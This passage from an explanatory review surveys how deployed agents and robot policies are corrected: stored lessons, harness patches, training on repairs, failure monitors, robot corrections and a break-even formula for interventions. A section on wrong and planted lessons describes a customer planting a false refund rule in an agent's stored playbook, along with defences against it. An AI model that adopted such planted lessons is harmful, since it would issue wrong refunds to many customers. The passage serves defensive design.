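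Fixed rules can block a change regardless of its score, for example if it permits a forbidden action. The remaining changes go through a canary test, a trial on up to eight simulated tasks, at least 80% of which must succeed. If fewer examples are available, one failure is enough to reject the change.

To test whether a fault returned, the researchers changed the format of a flight-booking tool in three early tasks and again in six later ones. Anneal made one correction and did not run into the fault in any later task. Reflexion and two other agents without such corrections ran into it in all six but worked around it each time, so all four agents completed every later task. In this test, the stored correction avoided repeated repairs but did not increase the number of completed tasks.

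On ordinary simulated shop tasks, Reflexion completed 98.7% and Anneal 94.7%. Without its mechanism for changing the graph, Anneal completed 68.0%. Hakim and colleagues also checked whether the corrections broke anything that had worked before. In three tests of 30 runs each, every run succeeded before and after the corrections, including runs that made valid use of the changed operations. The faults were artificial, and a correction for one tool does not carry over to a similar tool with different field names.

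Anneal's safeguards can also delay a useful correction. In another test, six orders failed because the shop had changed how its ordering tool verifies a login. Anneal proposed the right correction each time but referred it to a person, so none of the orders went through during the test. With the safeguards off, it installed the first correction immediately and completed all six. A retailer would probably accept this delay for changes to logins or payments.

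Anneal would not detect the kettle mistake by itself, because it reacts to failed operations and the bank accepts the 60 euros. Someone would have to report the overpayment. The graph could then require the agent to read the current returns rule before it issues a refund.

### When users report the mistake

SAMI, a Georgia Tech agent that introduces online students to each other, relies on such reports. It served more than 11,000 users over ten semesters. ChatGPT extracts details such as hobbies and places from the students' posts, and SAMI stores them in a knowledge graph to find people with something in common. Students often asked for corrections because a detail was wrong or out of date.

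*A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) adds a second layer that handles these requests. Suppose a student who lives in Atlanta mentions having lived in Seoul, and SAMI stores Seoul as the current home. When the student objects, the second layer compares the complaint with descriptions of SAMI's tasks to find where the error arose. It then calls a prepared function for that kind of error, changes the entry to Atlanta and explains the change to the student.

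Kim and colleagues tested this layer on 20 cases based on real student data, using short complaints they wrote themselves. It changed the knowledge graph correctly in 18 cases but identified the right task and error type in only 15. In a preliminary test with more detailed complaints, it handled all 20 correctly. SAMI was already in use, but these tests took place before the new layer's planned introduction in a course with more than 500 students in spring 2026.

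A correction in SAMI changes only one student's record, so ChatGPT may misread the next post about a former home in the same way. Correcting a returns rule helps every customer, but no customer should be able to edit the rule because so many people depend on it. Students are also a good source for where they live, whereas a customer who claims that opened kettles qualify for a full refund has something to gain.

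### Patches to the harness

The retailer can also turn a correction into code that runs regardless of what the agent has read. In *Harness-R1*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a separate 9-billion-parameter model to write such code. This model reads a set of failed runs and writes a patch for the harness, while the agent's own model stays frozen. The patch can add advice at the start of a run or before a decision, block or change an action before it takes effect, and respond to what the environment returns.

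In one set of ten WebShop runs, the agent kept buying products before choosing the colour the customer wanted. The patch blocked any purchase that exceeded the budget or lacked a required option, and showed the agent what to fix. Fully successful runs rose from two to five. For the kettle, a similar patch could block a refund unless the agent had opened the current returns page during the run.

The patch writer learns from the effect of its patches. During training, the agent repeats all n tasks in a set with the patch installed, including those it had already solved. The patch writer's reward is

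r = (1/n) · Σ (score with patch - score without patch)

A patch that fixes two runs and breaks two equally important ones therefore gets a reward of zero, and one that does more harm than good gets a negative reward.

Across three benchmarks, the patches raised Qwen3.5-9B's average success rate by 9.3 percentage points, from 44.3% to 53.6%. However, the patch writer had read the failures from these same tasks. A second test is more relevant to a retailer that wants to protect its next customer. For each benchmark, the patch writer read ten failures, and the researchers applied the resulting patch to all the other tasks. The success rate on these 1,270 tasks rose by 8.9 points, averaged over three repetitions.

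Much larger models without this training did worse. In the same test, patches by Qwen3.5-397B lowered success by 4.3 points, and those by DeepSeek-V4-Pro left it almost unchanged. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 39 valid patches for ALFWorld, and 21 of them lowered the success rate. The worst one cut the agent's successes from seven in ten to none by forcing it to put down the first of two objects too early. The agent had previously handled such tasks correctly.

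The trained patch writer also makes mistakes. One of its ALFWorld patches rescued six failed runs but made one that had succeeded fail. The checks before installation confirm only that a patch can run, so Shao and colleagues' method leaves the operator to test whether it helps. The retailer should rerun old cases with every new patch, including some where a full refund was right, because a patch that corrects decisions about opened kettles could block refunds for unopened ones.

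Removing the patches' code for checking actions before they take effect lowered performance by 3.9 points, and removing their responses to the environment lowered it by 3.3. The advice at the start of the run and the advice before decisions each contributed less than a point. Much of the gain thus came from code that intervened at a particular moment, which fits Sentry's results on when to show a lesson.

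### Repairs as training data

An operator that has the model's weights can eventually build its corrections into the model. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service, does this for its customer-service agent. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own 31-billion-parameter model.

An external language model continuously inspects the agent's conversations, and a separate review must confirm each failure. The system then determines whether the model or something else caused it, such as a tool or an unclear house rule. Engineers and component owners fix faults outside the model directly, because a model trained on those cases might learn to work around a broken tool instead of doing its job properly.

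In the kettle case, the inspection might find that last year's page should no longer be in the search results. Removing it would solve the problem without training. If the retailer had to keep the page, for example to cover purchases made under the old rule, the agent's choice of page would count as a model error.

For a model error, CARE cuts the conversation off just before the first wrong decision and constructs a verified repair. The model makes its own decision at this point. The teacher is a second copy of the same model that can also read the diagnosis and the repair. Training moves the first copy's word probabilities towards the teacher's, so that it learns to choose well without the extra information. Each case keeps the house rules that were in force at the time, which is meant to teach the model to follow whatever rules it receives instead of memorising that opened goods cost 20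 euros.

A new version is tested on simulated cases based on the latest house rules, and the resulting conversations are inspected. Its combined score must be at least as high as the current version's. It then has to do well in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, and a person has to approve the release. Over five rounds, the share of conversations found faulty in the inspection fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. User satisfaction with the new model was at first 4.6 percentage points lower than with GPT-5.4, but was 1.7 points higher in the latest period. These are the company's own figures, and what counts as faulty depends partly on another language model's judgement.

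The training method made a large difference. When Jiang and colleagues trained the model to prefer the repairs over its original decisions, it began handing cases to people immediately and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. The version that learned from a better-informed copy of itself passed 94.1%.

A playbook lesson can help the next customer within minutes, whereas CARE's corrections have to wait for the next release. Once released, those corrections take up no room in the prompt and don't need to be triggered. The operator can delete a single playbook lesson, but removing one of CARE's corrections usually means going back to an earlier version of the model.

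### Wrong and planted lessons

A stored lesson can turn one mistake into many. The agent may have misunderstood why a run failed, as in Nakayashiki's experiment with the unlucky tool, or the lesson may be right for only one customer. If software writes lessons from conversations with customers, someone could also plant a false one by claiming that a manager has approved full refunds for opened goods. If that claim ended up in the playbook, it would affect other customers' refunds too.

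Verification catches some bad lessons before the operator stores them. When Ji and colleagues let Sentry store lessons without checking for a recovery, its WebShop reward fell from 0.468 to 0.343. But of the 121 copied runs that recovered with Sentry's advice, 55 also recovered in the copy without it, so nearly half of the recoveries that passed the check might have happened anyway. Members of the research team audited Sentry's verdicts on whether an agent had recovered and agreed with 81.8% of them. It would be safer to test a lesson on several old cases, with and without it, and to check any claim about the rules against the official returns page.

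Such tests can miss a planted lesson that causes harm only in rare situations, so the operator also has to control who may approve each kind of lesson. The retailer could let software store a search tip automatically but require an employee to approve any lesson that affects payments. The employee needs to see where the lesson came from, because "Opened kettles qualify for a full refund" is less trustworthy if its only source is a message from a customer who wants a refund.

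Expiry protects against lessons that have become outdated. If the retailer changes the deduction to 10 euros, a stored lesson to deduct 20 euros will cause wrong refunds. The lesson should therefore refer to the current rule instead of repeating the amount, or expire when that rule changes. Sentry's lessons have no expiry date, and Ji and colleagues leave merging and pruning them to future work.

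Reversal limits the damage from a bad lesson that gets through anyway. Anneal records the source, reason and time of every change, together with the edits that would undo it. It also keeps a trust score based on the number of later successes s and failures f:

trust = (s + 2) / (s + f + 3)

If this score is below 0.3 after ten tasks, Hakim and colleagues' system marks the change for removal. That limit is generous, since a change with two successes and eight failures scores 4/13, or 0.31, and stays. A person's approval counts as five additional successes, so an approved change could fail in all ten tasks and still score 7/18, or 0.39. A retailer would want a much stricter limit for anything that affects refunds.

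Removing a lesson doesn't undo what the agent did while following it, and other lessons may have come from those runs. The harness should therefore record which lessons the agent saw in each run. If the retailer later finds a false rule about opened goods, it can look up the affected customers and check the lessons the software wrote from their cases.

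## How are robots corrected when their policy is frozen?

The retailer's support agent acts only through software, which can record its actions and often hold them back or offset them, but a robot arm that puts returned kettles on a shelf acts on the kettles directly. Many such robots now run on a vision-language-action policy (VLA), a network that receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the kettle on the top shelf", and outputs a short sequence of movements called a chunk. Each movement is usually seven numbers that set the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new images and plans again. In the tests in *FailureSpot* (2026), the policy π0 planned 50 movements at a time and carried out five, while OpenVLA planned and carried out one at a time.

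This leaves little time for a correction. In one simulated setup in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, the policy makes a new plan every 0.4 seconds, so a reviewer that takes ten seconds to answer is 25 decisions behind. A harness can restore a conversation or a database from a checkpoint, but software cannot undo a spilled drink. The correction is also a movement, so a wrong one can damage the robot or hurt someone. Shields, barrier functions and MORTAR can adjust a command in time, but they need a formal requirement, and "the mug is properly inside the microwave" is hard to formalize when the robot has only camera images.

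### Noticing that a movement is going wrong

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes robots that act erratically from robots that move steadily but make no progress. Current monitors build on this distinction.

An erratic policy keeps changing its plan. Consecutive chunks overlap in time, so the monitor can compare what the policy predicted for the same moments before and after it took new images. Agia and colleagues' method, STAC, samples a batch of plans at each decision, measures the statistical distance D between the old and new predictions, and adds up the distances:

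η_t = D_1 + D_2 + ... + D_t

The method raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a level that 95% of successful runs never reach. Because the sum only grows, slight jitter throughout a run can also trigger the alarm. Dubey's sum for language-model agents, by contrast, can shrink after a few ordinary steps.

A robot can have consistent plans even when it has stopped or is putting an object in the wrong place, so checking its plans for consistency can miss these failures. To catch them, Agia and colleagues gave GPT-4o a video of the run so far, along with the task and the time limit, and asked whether the robot was still making progress. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which they considered acceptable because a stalled robot needs a less urgent response than an erratic one.

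In ten failed and ten successful runs of a real robot pushing a chair, the STAC detector caught eight failures and raised one false alarm. The GPT-4o detector caught nine and raised none. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. In simulated tasks where most failures involved no erratic behaviour, STAC alone caught 44% of the failures and the two detectors together caught 93%.

Sampling a batch of plans at every decision takes a lot of computation for a large VLA. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares only the plans the policy makes anyway. Suppose the previous plan had the gripper at heights of 30, 28 and 26 cm over the next three moments, and the new plan has it at 30, 31 and 32 cm. The plans differ by 3 cm on average. Dividing by 2 cm, the range of heights in the new plan, gives a score of 1.5. The division makes a given difference count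 for more when the robot is moving slowly and precisely. Each new score makes up a tenth of a running average, so one change of plan is unlikely to cause an alarm.

A second detector compares the network's internal features with those it produced on its training data. It tends to warn earlier than the first detector and works better when the robot keeps repeating a failed movement. The two detectors need no recordings of failures, and together they add 1 to 3 milliseconds to a decision that takes 77 milliseconds with the policy π0.5 and 136 with X-VLA.

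On six real tasks, with about 80 runs per policy, the combination scored between 0.63 and 0.96 with π0.5 and between 0.86 and 1.00 with X-VLA. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every failed run is rated more suspicious than every successful one. The combination scored higher than STAC in 8 of the 12 comparisons. Seligmann and colleagues note that their method can still miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

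Correcting a robot requires an alarm before the damage is done, which is harder than detecting a failure afterward. *Failure Prediction and Classification* uses a probe called VLA-TuG, which reads the internal features of a vision-language-action (VLA) model. When the probe trains on failed runs, it uses only the part before the mistake becomes apparent. It adds 0.12 milliseconds per decision. The paper measures the share of failures the probe catches by the time the mistake is apparent, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Stopping runs at random would score at most 20% on this measure.

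| Tasks | Already in the training data | New to the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, five test settings | 67% to 75% | 39% to 48% |
| Real robot | 48% | 26% |

On new tasks with a real robot, the probe was only slightly better than stopping at random, although it did at least as well as the other monitors tested there. It also predicts the kind of failure, such as a missed grasp, so that the robot can respond accordingly. In one demonstration, the system paused the policy before a missed grasp and moved the gripper towards a mushroom. It then let the policy continue, and the robot picked the mushroom up. The team did not measure how often such corrections work.

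### What one sentence can fix

A person watching a robot fail can often say what went wrong. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) studied how much such a remark can help a frozen policy. They ran two vision-language-action models (VLAs) on 90 simulated household tasks that neither model had been trained on. One annotator sorted the instructions that led to failures into four groups.

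| What goes wrong | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | 47% | 50% | Asked for the middle bowl in a row, the robot takes the one in the middle of the camera image |
| Perception failure | 25% | 22% | Asked for the milk, it takes a can |
| Execution misalignment | 23% | 22% | It reaches for the right object but grasps a few centimetres too high |
| Multi-step planning | 5% | 7% | It completes the first part of the task and abandons the second |

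Their method, CorrectVLA, targets only execution misalignment, where the robot has the right target and plan but moves too far, too little or with the wrong force. A person watches one failed run and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds." A language model converts it into a direction, a size and a time window. The software then adds a small movement δ to each of the policy's movements a during that window:

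a_corrected = a + δ

"More" means 50% to 80% of the largest step the controller allows. The added movement builds up from zero and fades out, and then the policy continues by itself. In one task, π0.5 got stuck at a drawer until time ran out. Half a second of extra downward movement at the start was enough for it to put a bowl inside.

This kind of correction changes only how the robot moves, so it can't make the robot choose a different bowl or fold a shirt. Over 70% of the failing instructions therefore could not be corrected this way. Telling the robot to "take the other bowl" may not help either, because a policy that has misread the first instruction may also misread the second.

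In simulation, Kwon and colleagues repeated the failed runs with the correction. On tasks similar to those in training, 65 of 139 failures became successes, which raised the overall success rate from 93.1% to 96.3%. On the 90 new tasks, 33 of 328 failures became successes, and the overall rate rose from 27.1% to 34.4%. The correction worked best where the robot failed in the same way every time.

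These figures may overstate the correction's benefit. Kwon and colleagues did not rerun the failures without a correction, so some of the recoveries may be luck. For these figures, they also corrected only failed runs, so the figures don't measure how often the correction would make a successful run fail. When they applied it to all 50 runs of one task, putting a mug in a microwave, it fixed five of the nine failures (a recovery rate of 56%) but made eight of the 41 successes fail (a disruption rate of 20%). The robot ended up with three fewer successes, so on this task an operator who can't tell in advance which runs will fail would have been better off without the correction.

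The tests on a real robot arm are more convincing. Kwon and colleagues moved the arm's base, which made the arm miss most of its grasps. They then applied one correction to all ten trials of each failing run.

| Task after moving the base | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, familiar object (two conditions) | 10 of 30 in each | 30 of 30 in each |
| Pick and place, new object | 2 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
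| Folding a shirt, stacking boxes | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The uncorrected trials in these tests show that the arm would rarely have succeeded by luck. But with so few successes to lose, the tests provide little evidence about how often corrections make the arm fail when it would otherwise have succeeded.

Each correction took a person 40 to 80 seconds to write. GPT-5 mini, given the same videos and up to ten attempts per failure, rescued none of the simulated runs. It is a small model and the prompt was simple, so a better system might rescue some. However, Kwon and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot directly. Even when it seemed to understand the task, it made mistakes in lift height, approach angle and timing, which a correction of this kind has to get right.

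### A simple retreat against a learned corrector

If no person is watching, the robot needs an automatic correction. One approach is to train a second network that takes over when the policy gets stuck, moves the arm for a moment and hands control back. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues built such a corrector for π0.5 and compared it with a short script that moves the arm back to an earlier position (*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, 2026).

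The experiments used four tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. Correction helped in only one of them, in which the robot has to hit a block with a hammer. For each task, the software sets a time limit by finding when three quarters of successful practice runs had finished and adding 20%, which gives 148 steps for the hammer task. After that point, a stall monitor raises the alarm if the arm almost stops moving. A simpler version, the timer, raises it at step 148 regardless of what the arm is doing. Across 400 runs of the four tasks, the stall monitor caught all 208 failures and raised false alarms on 18% of the successful runs.

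A planning program that knew the exact position of every object rescued stuck runs in the simulator, and a filter kept only rescues of runs that the policy rarely completed unaided. The corrector learned from 116 such rescues, but it reads only the arms' 14 joint angles, not camera images. After an alarm, it takes over for 40 steps. The retreat script also runs for 40 steps, moving the arms back to where they were 120 steps before the alarm.

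The table shows the results for the hammer task, with 972 pairs of runs per row. The success rates for the two retreats were calculated from the differences Sheng and colleagues report.

| Correction | Success without it | Success with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned corrector, stall monitor | 54.0% | 67.5% | 13.5 points |
| Retreat, stall monitor | 54.3% | 69.2% | 14.9 points |
| Retreat, timer | 52.9% | 68.2% | 15.3 points |

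The differences between the three methods were small enough to be chance in both rounds of tests, so the planner, the filter and the training brought no measurable benefit over a timer and a short script. This doesn't prove that the methods are equally good, because the uncertainty was too large to meet the researchers' own standard for equivalence.

Each pair is two runs of the same scene, one with the correction and one without. Sheng and colleagues also reran each scene without correction as a resampling control.

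| Hammer task | With the learned corrector | Plain rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs that succeeded the second time | 63.5% | 43.2% |
| Successful runs that failed the second time | 29.1% | 36.8% |

So about two thirds of the apparent rescues would have happened anyway. The disruption rate in the second row, 29.1%, is also lower than the rate without correction. π0.5 picks its movements partly at random, and more than a third of its successes turned into failures when it tried again. Disruption rates therefore need a control just as much as recovery rates do. The gain of 13.5 points is the share of runs rescued minus the share disrupted, 46% · 63.5% - 54% · 29.1%.

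The improvement seems to come from getting the arm out of the position where it was stuck. Pausing the arm, or moving it the same way regardless of the scene, changed the success rate by less than two points. Using the planner itself at every alarm lowered success by about 15 points, although the researchers lost the detailed records for that test.

The result doesn't rule out a learned corrector that works better. This one had no camera images, and 27 of the 87 rescues chosen for the first three tasks began with a retreat, so it may have learned only to retreat. Anyone who builds a more elaborate corrector should still test it against a retreat with the same trigger, because any gain may come from the retreat, which needs no learning.

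Neither method had a clear effect on the other three tasks, which involved rotating an object with a QR code and placing objects to the left or right of others. In the left-placement task, the retreat spoiled more successful runs than a plain rerun did, by 12.6 percentage points. These results come from a simulator, and a real arm that retreats at the wrong moment could hit something.

### Trying again without resetting the scene

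Sheng and colleagues calculate that letting the robot finish, restoring the scene and trying again would raise success on the hammer task by about 20 points. A simulator can restore the scene instantly, but in a warehouse someone would have to put everything back. The robot in *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) tries again without restoring the scene. After a failed attempt, it returns its arm to the starting position, but a can it has knocked over stays on its side.

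Before the next attempt, the robot's policy learns from the failure in four steps:

1. A value network, trained beforehand on demonstrations, estimates at each moment how close the robot is to success. The software picks out the 10% of chunks after which this estimate changed for the worse by the most.
2. For each of these situations, the policy generates 64 alternative chunks. The software discards those that are too similar to the failed one or too far from it, and keeps the eight that a second value network rates highest.
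3. Ten short training steps make the policy more likely to produce the good alternatives and less likely to produce the failed chunk. This takes 1.5 to 3 seconds.
4. During the next attempt, the software adds small random movements, so that the robot also tries things the policy would not have proposed.

Hao and colleagues tested FAR on nine simulated tasks with diffusion policies, which produce movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. These policies were much smaller than VLAs, and each had learned a single task. The table gives average success rates.

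| Method | ManiSkill and RoboSuite | RoboMimic |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.0% | 52.2% |
| Up to five attempts, policy unchanged | 59.1% | 64.9% |
| Up to five attempts with FAR | 63.4% | 70.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 17.6 points for FAR is relative to a single attempt. Extra attempts alone account for about 12 of those points, so the random movements and learning from the failure together add only about five.

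In a separate comparison on some of these tasks, repeated attempts with an unchanged policy succeeded 68.3% of the time. Adding random movements raised this to 72.0%, adding the training steps raised it to 72.8%, and adding both raised it to 74.9%. Slightly shaking the arm therefore gave much of the benefit of learning from the failure. The averages varied by two to six points between repetitions, so it is uncertain which of the two components helps more. Strong jitter on a real arm can cause damage, so Hao and colleagues smoothed the random movements in their hardware tests. In those tests, FAR succeeded in seven more of the 60 episodes than a single attempt did, a gain of 11.7 points.

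Interrupting the robot earlier lowered its success rate. A version of FAR that intervened as soon as value estimates fell during an attempt succeeded only 56.2% of the time, well below plain repetition. It kept returning the robot to situations it had already been through. Letting a doubtful attempt continue was often better because the robot might still make progress, but this is only acceptable if a failed attempt causes no damage.

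FAR's ten training steps change the weights of the network that produces the movements, so the policy is not strictly frozen. If the operator discarded the changed weights after the task, FAR would resemble the adapters that language-model agents use for a single run. Hao and colleagues also do ordinary retraining in a second set of experiments, where they add successful retries to the training data and train the policy again.

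The method also requires access to the weights, a value network for the task, and a way to judge whether each attempt succeeded. A person judged this in the hardware tests. Hao and colleagues leave VLAs to future work. It isn't clear that ten quick training steps would work as well on π0.5, which has 3.6 billion parameters and many skills that an update could damage.

### Choosing among several movements

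An operator can correct a robot without changing the policy's weights by having the policy propose several action chunks and picking one. This is the same idea as Bel's choice between taps on a screen. V-GPS (2024) ranks the proposals with a learned value function that estimates how likely each is to lead to success.

When Hao and colleagues used V-GPS during repeated attempts, the robot succeeded 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.3% without it. They suspect that the value function's training data, which consisted only of demonstrations, included too few situations like those that follow a failure. Another selection method, Bellman-Guided Retrials, generates 16 chunks when the robot returns to a situation where it failed before, and picks the one that differs most from the failed chunk. It also made almost no difference. The success rate was 57.8% with it and 59.1% without it on ManiSkill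 and RoboSuite, and 65.1% with it and 64.9% without it on RoboMimic. One problem is that a failed attempt often moves the object, so avoiding the old movement may no longer make sense.

Both tests used small policies trained on 3 to 100 demonstrations per task. A VLA may propose a wider variety of movements, which would give the value function more to choose from. But selection can't help if every proposed grasp is 3 cm too high, whereas CorrectVLA's added movement could still lower the gripper to the object.

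Hao and colleagues do not report how long the selection takes. STAC also generates a batch of plans, so its running time gives a rough estimate. In the VLA-TuG tests, STAC added 21 milliseconds to each decision, which is short enough if the robot makes a new plan every 400 milliseconds. Seligmann and colleagues, who generated 32 plans per decision, found STAC too slow for live control and had to test it on recorded runs.

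## When does correction do more harm than good?

A correction can rescue many failing runs and still make an agent fail more often overall, because it can also spoil runs that would have succeeded, and most deployed agents have far more of those. Zhang's formula for revised answers shows this for single questions. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to whole runs and turns it into a test that operators can use before they switch a correction on.

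### The break-even failure rate

Let p be the share of runs that fail without correction, r the recovery rate and d the disruption rate. Zhang's formula then becomes:

change in success = p · r - (1 - p) · d

This is positive if p · r is larger than d - p · d. Adding p · d to both sides gives p · (r + d) > d, so correction helps only if

p > d / (r + d)

If the recovery rate r and the disruption rate d are equal, the threshold is 50%, so the correction helps only an agent that fails more often than it succeeds. Kwon and colleagues' correction for the mug and the microwave had a recovery rate of 56% and a disruption rate of 20%, so its threshold was a failure rate of 26%. The robot failed only 18% of the time without correction, so the correction lowered its success rate.

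Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on 50 household tasks from ALFWorld. The agent failed 89% of the time without correction. Correction rescued 12% of the runs that would have failed (the recovery rate) and spoiled 56% of those that would have succeeded (the disruption rate). At these rates, correction helps if the agent fails more than 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, of the time, so it should help here. The expected gain is 0.89 · 0.12 - 0.11 · 0.56 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. The pilot measured 4.7, which differs only because of rounding.

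This agreement doesn't confirm a prediction, because p · r is the share of all runs that the correction rescued and (1 - p) · d is the share it spoiled. Within a single pilot, the test only shows whether the correction rescued more runs than it spoiled. The formula makes a prediction when an operator applies the pilot's r and d to a different failure rate. At those rates, correction would lower the success rate of an agent that fails 10% of the time by 49 percentage points. That assumes r and d stay the same for a better agent, which is doubtful because they differed widely between the models in the study.

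### An accurate critic that made agents worse

The main experiment used a small critic, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on 7,636 steps from earlier runs to predict from a step whether the run would fail. On new tasks its AUROC was 0.94, which means it rated a random step from a failed run as riskier than a random step from a successful run 94% of the time.

When the estimated risk exceeded 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it choose again, or carried out the action and added a warning that it "may lead to task failure". It could intervene up to three times per run. Vasudev and colleagues tried both corrections with the critic's raw risk estimates and with estimates adjusted for overconfidence, which makes four variants. HotPotQA's questions require facts from several articles, and GAIA's assistant tasks involve web searches and other tools. The table shows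 success rates in percent.

| Benchmark and agent | No critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 49.7 |
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 31.1 | 23.3 |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 12.2 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 8.6 | 6.9 |
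| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 13.4 |
| ALFWorld, MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

Even the best variant's effect on success ranged from -30.0 to +2.8 points, and no variant helped on HotPotQA or GAIA. The 2.8-point gain has a p-value of 0.014 in a one-sided test of the best of four variants, but correcting for the four comparisons raises it to about 0.056. Rollback raised success by 4.7 points in the pilot but by 2.1 on the full set of 202 tasks.

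MiniMax lost so much partly because it often gave no answer. The share of runs without an answer on HotPotQA rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. In one Qwen run, the question was which star of the series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent identified the answer immediately, but the critic objected and the agent started a search. The critic then objected to the search too, and the run ended after 18 steps with no answer.

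All the harm on HotPotQA came from interventions at steps 0 and 1, in runs where the agent would have given the right answer at once. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend no interventions before step 2. That seems sensible for agents that answer questions but may not apply elsewhere. On ALFWorld, where every task takes several steps, allowing only late interventions removed Qwen's gain. Success was 4.3% with rollback and 5.8% with warnings, compared with 5.8% without a critic. The recommendation may also not suit retail agents, which need several steps before they can issue a refund.

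Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the interruptions themselves caused most of the harm, however accurate the critic was. In one comparison, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA was 51.0% with the critic and 49.0% with equally frequent random interruptions. Changing the alarm threshold didn't help, and a critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failures no better than the small one.

But the critic may have been much less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. In one set of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly without help. With the critic, 78 of the 100 runs received three or more interventions, so these must have included at least 36 of the 58 questions Qwen could answer without help. A critic that disturbs most good runs and does hardly better than random interruptions is poor at deciding when to intervene, even if it ranks recorded steps well.

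### What the alarm contributes

The rates r and d each depend on two things: how often the alarm fires, and what the correction does once it has fired. Vasudev and colleagues don't separate these in their formula, but the extension is simple. Let c be the share of failing runs that the alarm catches and f the share of good runs that it flags by mistake. Let r_c be the share of caught runs that recover and d_f the share of wrongly flagged runs that the correction spoils. If the system leaves all other runs alone, then r = c · r_c and d = f · d_f, so

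change in success = p · c · r_c - (1 - p) · f · d_f

When an alarm triggers correction, the share of alarms that are right, q, replaces p in the break-even condition, so correction helps when q > d_f / (r_c + d_f). The condition uses q because correction has to break even among the runs the alarm selects, which fail more often than average.

This explains the gain of 21 points in Dubey's repair experiment. Of 120 runs, 57 had failed, and the coded checks caught 55 of them. Naming the failed check then recovered 45%:

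(57/120) · (55/57) · 0.45 = 0.21

Since the checks flagged none of the 63 good runs, f was zero and there was nothing to subtract. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 4.6%, the highest value compatible with 63 clean runs at 95% confidence, and every false alarm spoiled a run, the loss would be only about 2.4 points. (A plain rerun of the same runs would have gained about 7 points, so the hint itself contributed about 13.)

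Dubey's statistical monitor, which caught 54% of the failures and flagged 17% of the good runs, would leave much less room for error. For a retail agent that fails in one case out of ten, the same repair would gain 0.1 · 0.54 · 0.45, or 2.4 percentage points, and lose 0.9 · 0.17 · d_f, where d_f is the share of wrongly flagged runs that the repair spoils. If d_f were above 16%, correcting the agent would lower its overall success rate.

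An alarm can also correctly detect an error and still interrupt a run that needed no help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,403 errors by agents that operated desktop programs and websites. The agents resolved 725 of them (52%) by themselves, often within a few steps. The share was 55% in the desktop tasks and 33% in the web tasks. These figures concern single errors, so an agent could resolve one and still fail the task for another reason. Even so, a detector that recognised every error would interrupt many runs that were about to recover, so the formula needs an alarm that detects runs that will fail.

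Duan and colleagues trained a system to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will resolve it. The system improved on the best existing method by 9% in relative terms.

### Choosing between finished runs

An operator can avoid interrupting the agent by letting it do the task twice and keeping the better result. Vasudev and colleagues calculated how much this could improve performance on HotPotQA if the operator always picked the better result. They compared it with a rollback that intervenes only in runs that would otherwise fail.

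| Agent | One run | Rollback in failing runs only | Better of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

With perfect foresight, rollback would thus add 4.0 to 7.7 points, and a perfect choice between two runs would add 6.7 to 11.0. Neither is available in practice. When two runs had different outcomes, choosing between them by the critic's scores gave the right one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen.

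Running a task several times and having a judge choose among the results doesn't necessarily help if the judge is weak. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) tested judges that choose among up to ten finished runs of the same task. When GPT-5.2 was the judge, the success rate was slightly lower with ten runs than with one. Majority voting did best with five runs and then declined. Extra runs may add correct results, but they may also add wrong ones that look convincing. A judge with refined instructions kept benefiting from extra runs, though the test covered only 14 tasks.

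*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) notes that a choice made after the agent has finished can't correct a run while it is going wrong. The alternative is to compare several proposed actions at each step, as Bel does with taps on a screen.

Letting two runs finish is also a problem if both have real consequences. If two retail agents each complete the kettle case, they will send two refunds, so the retailer can use this method only if the harness holds back every payment and e-mail until it has picked a run.

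### What would have happened without the correction

In Sheng and colleagues' robot tests, luck accounted for many apparent recoveries and disruptions. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, found a similar effect in groups of cooperating language-model agents. They repeated 54 successful web-task runs three times each, with the same settings and no correction. Of the 162 repeats, 85 (52%) failed, even though the model's sampling temperature was zero.

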